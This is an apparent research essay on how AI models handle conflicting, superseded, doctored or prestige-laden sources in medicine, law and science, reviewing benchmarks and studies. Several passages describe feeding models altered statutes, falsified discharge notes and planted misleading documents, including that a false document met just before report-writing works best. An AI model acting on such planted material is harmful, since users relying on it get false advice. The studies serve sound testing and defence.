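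Polling suggests that the wording of an answer matters. In April 2025, 63% of US adults had heard the claim that studies had proved a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, according to KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025). Fewer than 5% called it definitely true, and most answered "probably true" or "probably false". Parents who endorsed false claims about vaccines were twice as likely to delay or skip vaccinations. An answer that only reports expert disagreement would leave these undecided readers still undecided.

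Other factual disputes are still open. In these cases, a good answer gives the range that the evidence allows and names the study or measurement that would narrow it, rather than siding with the more prestigious body.

### Disagreements of value or threshold

Guideline authors can agree on the evidence and still set different thresholds, as the Task Force and the American College of Physicians partly did on mammograms. A more technical example is the start of active labour, when the cervix begins to open faster. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) puts it at 4 cm of dilation, the WHO's 2018 recommendations at 5 cm, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists at 6 cm.

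The number matters because staff judge whether labour is too slow only after the active part has begun. A woman who stays at 4 cm for several hours may count as delayed under NICE's definition but still be in early labour under the WHO's. An earlier starting point leads to more drugs and operations, some of them unnecessary, but a later one may delay help for a woman who needs it.

A model that blends conflicting guidelines can produce a rule that nobody recommends. The WHO's older labour chart started when the cervix was 4 cm open and set the minimum expected rate of opening at 1 cm an hour. Its 2018 recommendations moved the start to 5 cm and dropped the hourly rate as a reason to intervene, because many healthy labours are slower. Combining the new start with the old rate would bring back the unnecessary interventions that the WHO was trying to prevent. A good answer for a midwife keeps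 the guidelines separate, gives the one her clinic has adopted, and mentions the other if it would change what she does next.

Emergency contraception raises a similar problem. Packaging for levonorgestrel, the most common emergency pill, usually sets a limit of 72 hours after sex, while WHO guidance allows up to 120 hours. The pill works less well as time passes, so the two limits partly reflect how much effectiveness a regulator or guideline committee requires. If a woman asks after 80 hours, an answer based on the packaging might be that she is too late. A better answer is that she can still act but should do so immediately, and that a copper coil or another pill, ulipristal, is likely to work better by then. A model can give this answer without declaring either document wrong.

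Both subjects appear among 16 pairs of conflicting passages that researchers gave to MAM-AI, an assistant for midwives in Zanzibar. A set this small can expose an obvious fault but can't establish that a system is safe. A system with a 17% chance of failing on each pair, or about one in six, would still handle all 16 correctly about one time in twenty (0.83¹⁶ = 0.05).

### Disagreements about different patients

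Some guidelines conflict because they rely on studies of different groups of patients. Doctors long treated chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis or ME/CFS, with graded exercise, a programme in which the patient does a little more at fixed intervals. NICE recommended it in 2007 for mild and moderate cases. In 2019, a review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of trials, concluded that exercise therapy probably reduces fatigue. In 2021, NICE told clinicians not to offer graded exercise programmes.

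Much of the dispute is about who was in the trials. Many patients get worse for days after slight exertion, a symptom called post-exertional malaise. NICE's 2021 guideline requires this symptom for diagnosis, but the trials that Cochrane reviewed used older definitions that did not. A treatment could therefore help the average trial participant and harm patients who meet NICE's definition. NICE also had less confidence than Cochrane in the results themselves, because participants knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own fatigue.

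ARCagent, another medical AI system, flags the dispute over graded exercise. A warning is better than a confident answer drawn from one side, but patients need to know more than that experts disagree. The system should ask whether exertion makes the patient worse, or give separate advice for patients with and without this symptom, called post-exertional malaise. It should tell patients who have it that the positive trials may not apply to them and that NICE advises against graded exercise.

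The vaccine schedules raise the same issue. According to the August order, the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any comparable country. CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations* reports that HHS's assessment had cited countries such as Denmark. But a schedule can reasonably depend on how common a disease is, how reliably clinics identify infected mothers, and how easily a sick child can reach a hospital. Denmark's schedule may therefore suit Danish children without suiting American ones. A model that treats the two schedules as competing answers to the same question fails to account for these differences.

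### Superseded guidelines

Successive editions of the same guideline conflict only in appearance, since the newer edition has normally replaced the older, but models still give the old answer. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built medical questions from systematic reviews, including 512 on which the conclusion had changed over time. All eight language models they tested relied to some extent on outdated conclusions.

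One plausible cause is repetition. An old recommendation has had years to spread through textbooks, patient leaflets and exam questions, while its replacement may appear in only a few documents. NICE's 2007 advice on graded exercise, for example, circulated for 14 years before NICE withdrew it. Retrieval can supply the new edition, but if the document library holds both, it may return the old one, which carries the same respected name.

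Document dates help only if the model also has each document's status. For most guidelines, the latest edition is the one in force, but the US vaccine schedule in force in October 2026 was an older one, from May 2025. Medical library maintainers should record whether each document is current, suspended or withdrawn, and what replaced it. When the status is clear, a good answer gives the current advice and mentions a version no longer in force only if the user seems to be relying on it.

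### False advice in a clinical note

All of this assumes that the documents are genuine. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Digital Health*, tested 20 language models on false medical claims. Some claims came from Reddit, some were single false recommendations that the researchers inserted into real hospital discharge notes, and the rest were in short clinical scenarios that physicians had checked. One altered note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe it.

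The models accepted false claims far more often from discharge notes (just under half) than from social media (about 9%), and accepted about 32% overall. Some of the gap between the two sources presumably comes from the format, since a discharge note looks like a professional's work and most of its contents are true.

However, the claims differed as well as the sources, so this is not strictly a source preference. Myths on social media are often well known, and models have been trained on many pages that debunk them, whereas no such pages exist for a new error about one patient's treatment.

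Another part of the experiment tested the effect of authority more directly. The researchers repeated each claim with various bad arguments attached. An appeal to the authority of a senior clinician raised the acceptance rate by only about three points, to roughly 35%. An appeal to popularity lowered it to about 12%, perhaps because "everyone says" is common in the misinformation that models learn to reject. The three-point increase is small compared with the gap between notes and posts, so the content and form of the notes probably mattered more than any explicit claim to expertise. Stating the appeal to authority explicitly may also have made some models more likely to reject the claims, in which case the increase understates how much a plain, official-looking note can mislead them.

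A model that summarises hospital records can't simply treat them as unreliable, because they are usually its only evidence about the patient. It has little choice but to rely on a blood pressure reading in a discharge note, for example. But it can check the note's treatment advice against medical knowledge. If the note recommends cold milk for internal bleeding, the model can tell the clinician that the note contains this advice and warn that it looks wrong.

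## Law: when the ranking of sources is itself a rule

A paediatrician who thinks an agency has made a mistake can follow better evidence, but a trial judge has to follow a higher court's precedent even when it seems wrong. So lawyers can't rank sources by reliability alone. They first have to work out which source governs under the legal system's own rules.

### How law orders its sources

In the United States, a statute that conflicts with the Constitution is invalid, and so is a regulation that goes beyond the statute authorising it. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) explains that the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen described legal systems in general this way, with each rule taking its validity from a higher one.

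Case law is harder to rank. A statute overrides judge-made rules, such as those on negligence. But when a court interprets a statute, the courts below it must accept its reading until a higher court rejects it or the legislature changes the statute. The Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution stands until the Court overrules itself or the states ratify an amendment.

When two rules have equal rank, the later one normally prevails over the earlier, and the specific one over the general. These principles can conflict. Suppose a 2010 statute requires twelve months' notice to end a farm lease, and a 2020 statute requires three months' notice to end any lease. Courts will usually keep applying the older, more specific rule to farm leases, unless the legislature evidently meant to replace it.

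A court's decision binds the courts below it in the same line of appeal. Elsewhere it is only persuasive, meaning judges may consider it. A federal trial court in Georgia must follow the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Even if the trial court finds a decision from the appeals court in New York better reasoned, it can't follow that decision over a conflicting one from the Eleventh Circuit.

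None of these rules ranks sources by how often they are cited. Courts cited *Roe v. Wade* for almost fifty years, but it lost its force the day the Supreme Court decided *Dobbs* in 2022. Any large collection of legal text still contains decades of opinions that treat *Roe* as good law. De Martim draws on another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, to argue more generally that a rule's prevalence in a body of text is only evidence of its validity. Being recent isn't enough either, since a Supreme Court decision from 1950 outranks a trial court ruling from last week.

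### When two appeals courts disagree

In early 2019, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether an employer could fire someone for being gay. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination "because of sex". The Eleventh Circuit held in 2017 that the ban did not cover sexual orientation, but the Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held in 2018 that it did.

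If a worker in New York had asked a chatbot that spring whether they could sue under Title VII, the right answer would have been yes. For a worker in Atlanta, the right answer would have been that the local federal courts would have to dismiss the claim.

Weighing the two courts' credibility can't produce both answers, because it gives everyone the same one. Counting courts would have misled the New Yorker, since most of the appeals courts that had ruled on the question agreed with the Eleventh Circuit, and preferring the newer decision would have misled the worker in Atlanta. A vague blend ("you may be protected") would have helped neither. If a user doesn't mention a location, the model should ask for it or give the answer for each region.

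The worker in Atlanta also needed to know that the courts disagreed, because the Supreme Court often takes a case to settle such disagreements. A good answer would have given her the local rule first, then explained that it might change and that she should file before the deadline to keep her claim alive. Gerald Bostock, a county employee in Georgia, lost in the Eleventh Circuit and appealed. In June 2020 the Supreme Court ruled for him, and the answer became yes in every state. The Eleventh Circuit's 2017 opinion is still online, and its text doesn't show that the Supreme Court later rejected its reasoning.

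### Newer law and older events

A new statute usually governs only what happens after it takes effect. If a company guaranteed a loan in 2016 and the law on guarantees changed in 2021, a court deciding the dispute in 2023 will normally apply the old law.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested this with Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, after the Civil Code of 2021 had replaced several older statutes. They collected 51,956 judgments and ran nine models on samples of them. Each model read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, then had to pick the provisions that applied and the right version of each. The score is

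score = provisions with the right version ÷ provisions that the court or the model picked

If a court applied two old provisions and the model chose one correctly but gave the Civil Code's version of the other, the model would score 50%.

All nine models scored above 70% when the Civil Code governed and below 25% when the older law did. For each model, between 69% and 94% of errors came from applying the Civil Code to a case governed by the older law. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three now have successors, but they are newer than the models in most legal tests.

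Huang and colleagues conclude that the models have the legal knowledge but don't apply it to the case. The models identified which statute a provision came from at least 88% of the time, and they correctly answered over 80% of a short set of questions about the transition rules. More reasoning didn't consistently help, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1% to 3% on old-law cases at every level of effort. A mild hint about the timing of laws helped much more. It raised Gemini's score from about 14% to about 50% and GPT-5.4's, at high effort, from 24% to 42%, but Claude's only to between 10% and 13%. Assuming that current law applies is sensible for most everyday questions, but it fails badly for a dispute about an old contract.

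US courts normally apply a new Supreme Court interpretation to earlier events in any case that is still open, so a model can't solve the problem by always using the law as people understood it at the time of the events. Bostock's employer fired him in 2013, and he won on a reading of the statute that the Court adopted seven years later.

### Genuine and altered EU law

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle relations between laws. Its 1,127 multiple-choice questions cover pairs of European Union acts from 1953 to 2025. In each pair, one act affects the other in one of seven ways, such as repealing it openly, repealing it by implication, correcting it or extending its validity. A language model wrote the questions, and another graded the drafts.

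One question concerns two fishing regulations from 1983. The newer one replaced the rules for saithe, but herring stayed under a third regulation. The model must identify which rules governed catches of each fish on 30 December 1983.

Seven models answered the questions first from stored knowledge, then with the two genuine acts in the prompt, and then with altered copies. The altered fishing regulation has the word "UNIFORM" in its title and a new clause covering all fishing voyages, so it appears to govern herring too. The prompt included a warning that details might be incomplete or misleading. For comparison, the researchers used medical exam questions with background passages written by a language model, again in original and altered versions.

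| Model | Law: no documents | Law: genuine | Law: altered | Medicine: no documents | Medicine: original | Medicine: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
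| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

Six of the seven models scored below the 25% that guessing would give on the altered acts, so the changes were steering them to a particular wrong answer. Altering only a fifth of the passages was enough to lower GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy on law to about 36%.

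Molfetta and colleagues conclude that misleading sources do more damage in law than in medicine, but their figures don't support this well. With altered text, four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law, and five lost more accuracy in medicine compared with having no documents. Most of the contrast comes from the two GPT-OSS models, which stayed above 50% in medicine. Genuine documents did help far more in law, but the researchers designed the legal questions to require the documents, whereas doctors are supposed to answer the medical ones from memory.

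The evidence that larger models are more easily misled is also thin. Within the same family, accuracy on altered acts rose slightly from Qwen3 4B to 8B and barely moved from GPT-OSS 20B to 120B. The paper's index of "citation sycophancy" makes the trend look stronger. If *G* is accuracy with genuine acts and *A* is accuracy with altered ones, the index is

1 − (G − A) ÷ (1 − A) = (1 − G) ÷ (1 − A)

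and a lower value is supposed to mean more deference to bad sources. But the right-hand side is just the error rate with genuine acts divided by the error rate with altered ones, so a model can get a worse score by reading genuine law better. Llama scores 32.0 ÷ 68.2, or 0.47, and GPT-OSS 120B scores 7.5 ÷ 86.6, or 0.09. If Llama read genuine acts as well as GPT-OSS 120B does and was no easier to mislead than before, its index would fall to 7.5 ÷ 68.2, or 0.11. Nearly all of the gap between the two models therefore comes from their accuracy on genuine acts.

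The paper's broadest conclusion is that models treat law as unstructured text rather than binding precedent. This is hard to reconcile with the results on genuine acts. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 98.8% of the questions on implied repeal, which require a model to work out how one act affects another when no clause expressly repeals the older one. The benchmark also can't test precedent, because it contains only regulations, directives and other acts of EU institutions, and no court judgments.

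Molfetta and colleagues also cite a test with ordinary law exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 65% of them when shown only the answer options, compared with 52% in medicine. This suggests that the options in legal exams reveal the answer more often, but it is weak evidence of how a model treats a statute in its prompt.

The experiment does show that these models rarely notice a doctored statute, even after a warning. A lawyer given only the altered pages might also miss the change, but lawyers can look up the official text. The models could not, and the GPT-OSS and Gemini models also ran with little reasoning. A current model with a search tool might do much better if it used the tool to check the statute.

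### Recognising an overruled case

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision expressly overruled the earlier one. In the first task, each model received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and had to name every case that decision overruled. In the second, the model had to confirm that the later case overruled the earlier one. The third asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible.

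| Model | Named the overruled cases | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

GPT-5 was less safe than the middle column suggests. It wrongly denied that a case had been overruled 55 times and almost never answered "unknown", while Gemini 2.5 Pro made that error only 5 times and answered "unknown" 131 times. A lawyer who gets "unknown" will look the case up, but one who gets a confident "no" may cite an overruled case in court.

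Both models rejected every reversed question, probably because comparing the two years was enough to rule it out. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that the models rely on shallow logic. GPT-5 also did much worse on older opinions, naming the overruled cases 82% of the time for decisions since 1954 but only 35% for those before 1882, although there were just 17 decisions that old. All five models date from mid-2025 and are now old. The test also measures how well a model finds a statement in a long document, and newer models may be better at that.

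Courts more often weaken a precedent than overrule it. Lawyers track this with citators, commercial services whose editors label how later cases treat earlier ones. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2025) tested four models on 239 citations that such services had flagged as negative. The models were given the relevant paragraphs and had to sort each citation into one of five groups, such as "invalidated", "criticised or questioned" and "conflict noted".

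Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 79.1% correct. But "limited or distinguished" was an acceptable label for 156 of the 239 citations, so always choosing it would have scored 65%. With 16 finer labels, GPT-5 mini did best, with 67.7%. These models are also old now.

The weakest results matter most here. Gemini missed 9 of the 30 labels for invalidated precedents. It found 12 of the 16 noted conflicts between authorities but also reported 22 conflicts where the expert labels had none. Demir and Canbaz note that commercial citators also make mistakes, and they took their correct labels from a review that found many of those mistakes.

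### Why similarity search loses rank and date

In these tests the researchers gave the model the decisive text, but in a product, software has to find it first. A typical retrieval system converts each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers, with similar lists for text that is similar in wording or meaning. It then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. This comparison does not account for which court wrote a passage, whether a later court overruled it, or when a statute took effect.

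De Martim gives the example of a user who asks whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added housing to the list of social rights in 2000. The versions before and after the amendment share most of their words, so the numbers a retrieval system uses to represent them are nearly the same, and the system may well return the current text. Storing every version with its dates would solve this case, but it wouldn't be enough for the constitution's presumption of innocence. That wording has stayed the same since 1988, while Brazilian courts have repeatedly changed their minds about whether it allows prison after a first failed appeal.

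Splitting documents into passages can also separate a legal clause from its context, as it could with the CDC's autism page. One item in Brazil's constitution lists "religious entities and temples of any cult", but the rule that the state may not tax them appears only in the clauses above it. If the system retrieves only the item, the model doesn't receive the rule.

In *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) measured how often search finds the document that currently controls. A system that returns five passages will miss the controlling one whenever five others resemble the question more closely, which is likely when the later document uses different vocabulary. On pairs of Supreme Court cases in which one overruled the other, ordinary similarity search succeeded 17% of the time. A two-stage method that first finds the relevant decision, then looks for later documents on the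 same matter that replace it, succeeded 93% of the time.

The two-stage method depends on identifying what counts as replacement. Bacellar's proofs assume that this is always clear and that only one kind of authority is involved. The 2019 disagreement over Title VII violates the second assumption, because neither appeals court could replace the other's decision. Bacellar leaves combining date and jurisdiction for future work.

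Developers can also avoid the problem by limiting the search to a safer collection. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a tool that searches past briefs, internal documents and public directives, because a search of all case law could return decisions that are no longer good law. The collection includes alerts about overturned cases. But lawyers using the tool can find only what colleagues have already written about.

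Models do worse without retrieval. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) gave 21 models legal questions drawn from real US opinions and asked for the cases the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, at least 94% of failures were specific but unreliable answers rather than admissions of uncertainty. The scoring is harsh, since a real and relevant case counts as wrong if the court didn't cite it. The models did much better at checking a citation than at producing one.

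Even a correct citation doesn't prove that the model relied on the cited source. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) found that models often name a legal authority that their answers don't depend on. A model trained for legal reasoning showed no more dependence than general-purpose models.

### Comparisons with lawyers and judges

Lawyers make mistakes too, and AI products already make fewer on ordinary research questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of October 2025 put about 200 questions on US law to ChatGPT, three specialised legal AI products and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. The AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, while the lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext.

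Unlike most benchmarks, this one graded answers partly on the rank of the sources they cited. Citations made up 40% of the score, and an answer lost marks for relying on a lower court when a higher one had ruled, on a court whose rulings weren't binding, or on superseded law. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The specialised products beat ChatGPT by 6 points on citations.

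The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, which LawNext reports included reconciling conflicting authorities. Vals AI describes their advantage more broadly, as understanding context, reviewing several jurisdictions and making judgments. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions and ChatGPT's scores did not drop.

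The study also made choosing the right law easier than it is in practice, because each question came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law". People who ask a chatbot about being fired seldom add one. (Tang and Lin's audit made it easier still, since each contract question came with the relevant excerpt.) The products date from July 2025, and the three largest legal research companies did not take part, so the results are weak evidence about the tools lawyers use now.

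One question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer, three, was correct in March 2025 but became outdated just before the products answered, when Colorado's repeal of its law took effect on 1 July. ChatGPT named the two remaining states but cited only an article, not a statute.

A model that is given a precedent and can identify its status may follow it more closely than a judge would. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students behaved like GPT-4o. Prompts meant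 to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge failed.

In another experiment, judges and models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. According to an April 2026 lecture by Posner, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the models applied the rules without a mistake. This is further evidence that models don't treat law as unstructured text. Together with the Chinese results, it suggests that models can apply a rule about which law governs when the task calls for it, but often don't when the question is about something else.

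Posner doubts that such consistency makes a good judge. He argues that models learn from the reasons judges publish, which don't fully explain how judges decide. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein also argue, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. For someone deciding whether to sue, the governing rule may not predict the outcome. A model that follows precedent faithfully may state the law correctly but misjudge that person's chances before a judge who feels sorry for the other side.

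## Science: journals, prestige and the strength of evidence

Publication in a journal cannot make a weak result true, whereas a Supreme Court decision binds lower courts even when its reasoning is poor. A model that reads scientific work therefore has to judge the standing of the venue separately from the strength of the study. Standing here means the journal or conference, its citation record and the authors' institutions. The strength of a study depends on its design and size, whether other teams have repeated the result, and how it fits with the rest of the evidence.

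### A small trial in a famous journal

Suppose a famous journal publishes a trial of a new blood pressure drug, with 20 patients taking the drug and 20 taking a placebo. The drug lowers blood pressure by 8 points more than the placebo does. A modest journal publishes a systematic review, which gathers all the trials its authors can find. The review covers 3,000 patients in each group and puts the difference at 1 point. If patients' readings have a standard deviation of 12 points, the margin of error on each result is roughly

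1.96 × 12 × √(2 ÷ patients per group)

or 7.4 points for the small trial and 0.6 for the review. The usual way to combine such results weights each by its precision, which here depends only on the number of patients. The review gets 150 times the weight of the trial, and the combined estimate is

(1 × 8 + 150 × 1) ÷ 151 = 1.05 points

The journals' names play no part in this calculation. They can still matter indirectly, because a leading journal's referees may catch serious flaws that others miss. But editors also like striking results, so a famous journal's name on a small, surprising study can be a reason for caution. This trial could reach statistical significance only by finding a difference of at least 7.4 points. If the true difference is 1 point, about one in 22 such trials would find a significant benefit, and the benefit it reported would be more than seven times the true one.

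The review isn't automatically right either. If most of its trials had the same flaw, such as patients guessing which pill they were taking, its narrow margin of error would be misleading. A model has to read the methods to find such a flaw. The venue is most useful when the model has only a title and a journal name.

### Changing only the venue

In the experiments that varied a source's name and held content fixed, Khan and colleagues found that models matched venues to subjects fairly well. Models preferred the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of its comparisons for papers on health and medicine, but in only 19% for papers on computer vision. They also favoured leading conferences in their own fields, ACL for papers on computational linguistics and CVPR for papers on computer vision.

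This is a sensible way to judge a venue's expertise, but some results were odd. *PNAS* and *Nature Human Behaviour*, which cover many fields, ranked highly on almost every subject. *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above WMT, a machine translation conference, for computational linguistics papers. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were either following perceived prestige or unfamiliar with some venues.

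When the researchers replaced names with a citation measure called the H5-index, the models consistently favoured higher scores. A venue has an H5-index of 100 if 100 of the papers it published in the past five years have at least 100 citations each. The models used this number much more consistently than they used news outlets' ages or follower counts. The index is a reasonable guide to a venue's influence, but a journal can raise it by publishing more papers of the same quality, and it does not reflect the design of any one study.

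*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of prestige among papers that differed in content. The researchers gave eight models 250 computer science questions, each with ten real papers, and asked for the paper that best addressed the question. The models saw each paper's title and abstract, along with its venue, citation count and authors. The researchers then swapped these credentials between high- and low-prestige papers and asked again. The models changed 39.2% of their recommendations.

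The newer models changed their recommendations less often. GPT-5.4 changed 22.4% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 24.8% and Gemini 3 Flash 26.9%, compared with 63.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same prompt.

High-prestige papers made up 30% of each list but received 52.1% of recommendations with their own credentials, and 32.5% when these were swapped for low-prestige ones. Low-prestige papers made up 20% of the list, and the swap raised their share from 11.8% to 20.2%. Both groups' shares were then close to what a random draw would give, as if the advantages of content and credentials had cancelled out. Giving elite credentials to middling papers had a much smaller effect, raising their share from 20.8% to 22.8%.

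In a pilot with three small models, the venue had more weight than any other single credential, at 35% of the total. Two measures of the authors' citation records together had 48%, the paper's own citation count had 14%, and the authors' institutions had 3%. Jinadu and colleagues count any recommendation that changes with these credentials as biased, because the user asked for relevance and a better venue can't make a paper more relevant. That judgment would be harder to defend if the user had asked which paper to believe.

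### Highly cited work

Models also favour well-known papers when they supply references themselves. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the real ones had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for the relevant fields.

This comparison exaggerates the bias, because any reference list is full of highly cited papers. If nine papers have 50 citations each and a tenth has 1,000, a randomly chosen reference to one of the ten will point to the tenth 69% of the time (1,000 ÷ 1,450). A fairer test compares models with human authors. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes such work by Algaba and colleagues, who found that models amplify the human preference for highly cited papers. The models' reference lists also favoured prestigious venues, recent work and short titles.

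Citations measure attention, and a paper can attract them by being wrong in an interesting way. They also take time to build up. In the blood pressure example, the surprising small trial could easily have more citations than the newer review that corrects it.

### Relevance and the look of science

Early evidence suggested that looking scientific did little to make a text more convincing to models. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4 disputed questions, including whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Each prompt contained two web passages with opposite answers and no source names. The researchers then edited passages to see which changes made models more likely to adopt their answers. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone had no effect or made a passage slightly less convincing. Adding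 an opening line stating that the text was about the question made it much more convincing.

Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people find credible. The first claim is persuasive, since a line stating a passage's subject is no reason to believe the passage. The second is weaker, because references that an editing program adds to an unchanged argument don't make it stronger, and a model may be right to ignore them.

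In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged that only 41% of the retrieved passages cited by GPT-4o were relevant, and 43% of those cited by Llama 3.1 8B. Both models left out more than half of the relevant passages they had received. These results can be reconciled with the earlier finding about relevance if models respond to how closely a passage resembles the question, which is easier to detect than whether the passage helps answer it.

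More recent systems seem to respond to scientific form. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested research agents, which search for information over many steps and then write a report. The researchers supplied misleading documents on 100 tasks and counted how often the final report endorsed the false conclusion. The agents were Google's Gemini Deep Research and six open-source set-ups, which combined two agent frameworks with three models.

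| Misleading source | Reports adopting the false conclusion, open-source average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| High-authority institution | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority institution | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority institution | 46.2% | 8% |
| Written as a paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Written as a blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| Written as a news article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Written as a social media post | 37.5% | 28% |

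In the open-source systems, a source's format mattered more than its institution's authority. Changing a paper to a post lowered adoption by 23.5 points, while changing a high-authority institution to a low-authority one lowered it by 14.8. Blogs also did better than news articles, contrary to their usual reputations. Zhu and colleagues describe Gemini's results as broadly similar to the others, but authority mattered more for Gemini, with a gap of 46 points compared with 26 for format.

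A text written as a paper normally includes methods and figures, and a post often doesn't, so the agents may have been responding partly to what looked like stronger evidence, not only to the format. That is reasonable when the evidence is real. But a document's description of its methods can be as false as its conclusion, so an agent can't establish a study's strength from the document alone. It has to look for a trial registration, the underlying data or another team's results.

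The models could do this kind of check. Five models with search tools, including all three used in the open-source agents, had classified every document in the final set as misleading when checking it was their only task. But the agents then adopted many of those documents' claims while doing research. Similarly, the models in the Chinese law experiment knew the rules on old and new statutes but often didn't apply them.

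A single misleading document raised the open-source average from 0% to 54.7%, and using up to five never raised it above 61.0%. Timing mattered far more than adding documents. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they encountered it at the start, and in 85.5% when they encountered it just before writing, with no research left that might have contradicted it.

### Bixonimania

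An invented eye disease shows how a source's form and standing can reinforce each other outside a laboratory test. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up "bixonimania", which supposedly caused sore eyes and discoloured eyelids in people who spent too long at screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

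In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes the clues she planted in a fake paper on bixonimania, a disease she had invented. She gave the lead author a name that translates as "the Lying Loser", thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements, and stated in the methods section that the whole paper was made up. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström gave only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis or allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out.

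She had expected the preprints to be filtered out of training data, and was surprised that the chatbots used them. The timing suggests that the first answers came from web search, because the chatbots were repeating the name within weeks and developers usually take months to train and release a model.

The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), went online on 6 May, too late to explain the answers from April. It had little standing but looked like strong evidence, because its abstract reports a randomised trial of 50 people and a highly significant result (p < 0.001). The abstract doesn't contain the confession, so a model that retrieved only the abstract would have missed the clearest sign of a hoax.

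The disease gained credibility when other researchers cited it in a peer-reviewed journal as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots then treated it as better established. She gives no measurements, but a model that trusts peer review would be expected to respond this way. The citation added no evidence, because the researchers had evidently not read the preprint closely. The journal retracted their article in March 2026, and the preprint server withdrew the fake trial on 10 April, nearly two years after posting it.

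### Retracted papers

A retraction removes a paper from the evidence, however prestigious the journal. It doesn't prove the paper's claim false, but anyone who still believes it needs another reason to. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of OLMo 3 7B confidently repeating a claim without accounting for later corrections.

Models rarely recognize that a paper has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. Without web access, GPT-OSS 120B described 82% of them as not retracted, Gemma 3 27B 84% and DeepSeek R1 70B 88%. The models often explained that the text didn't mention a retraction, which suggests they relied on the abstract rather than their stored knowledge.

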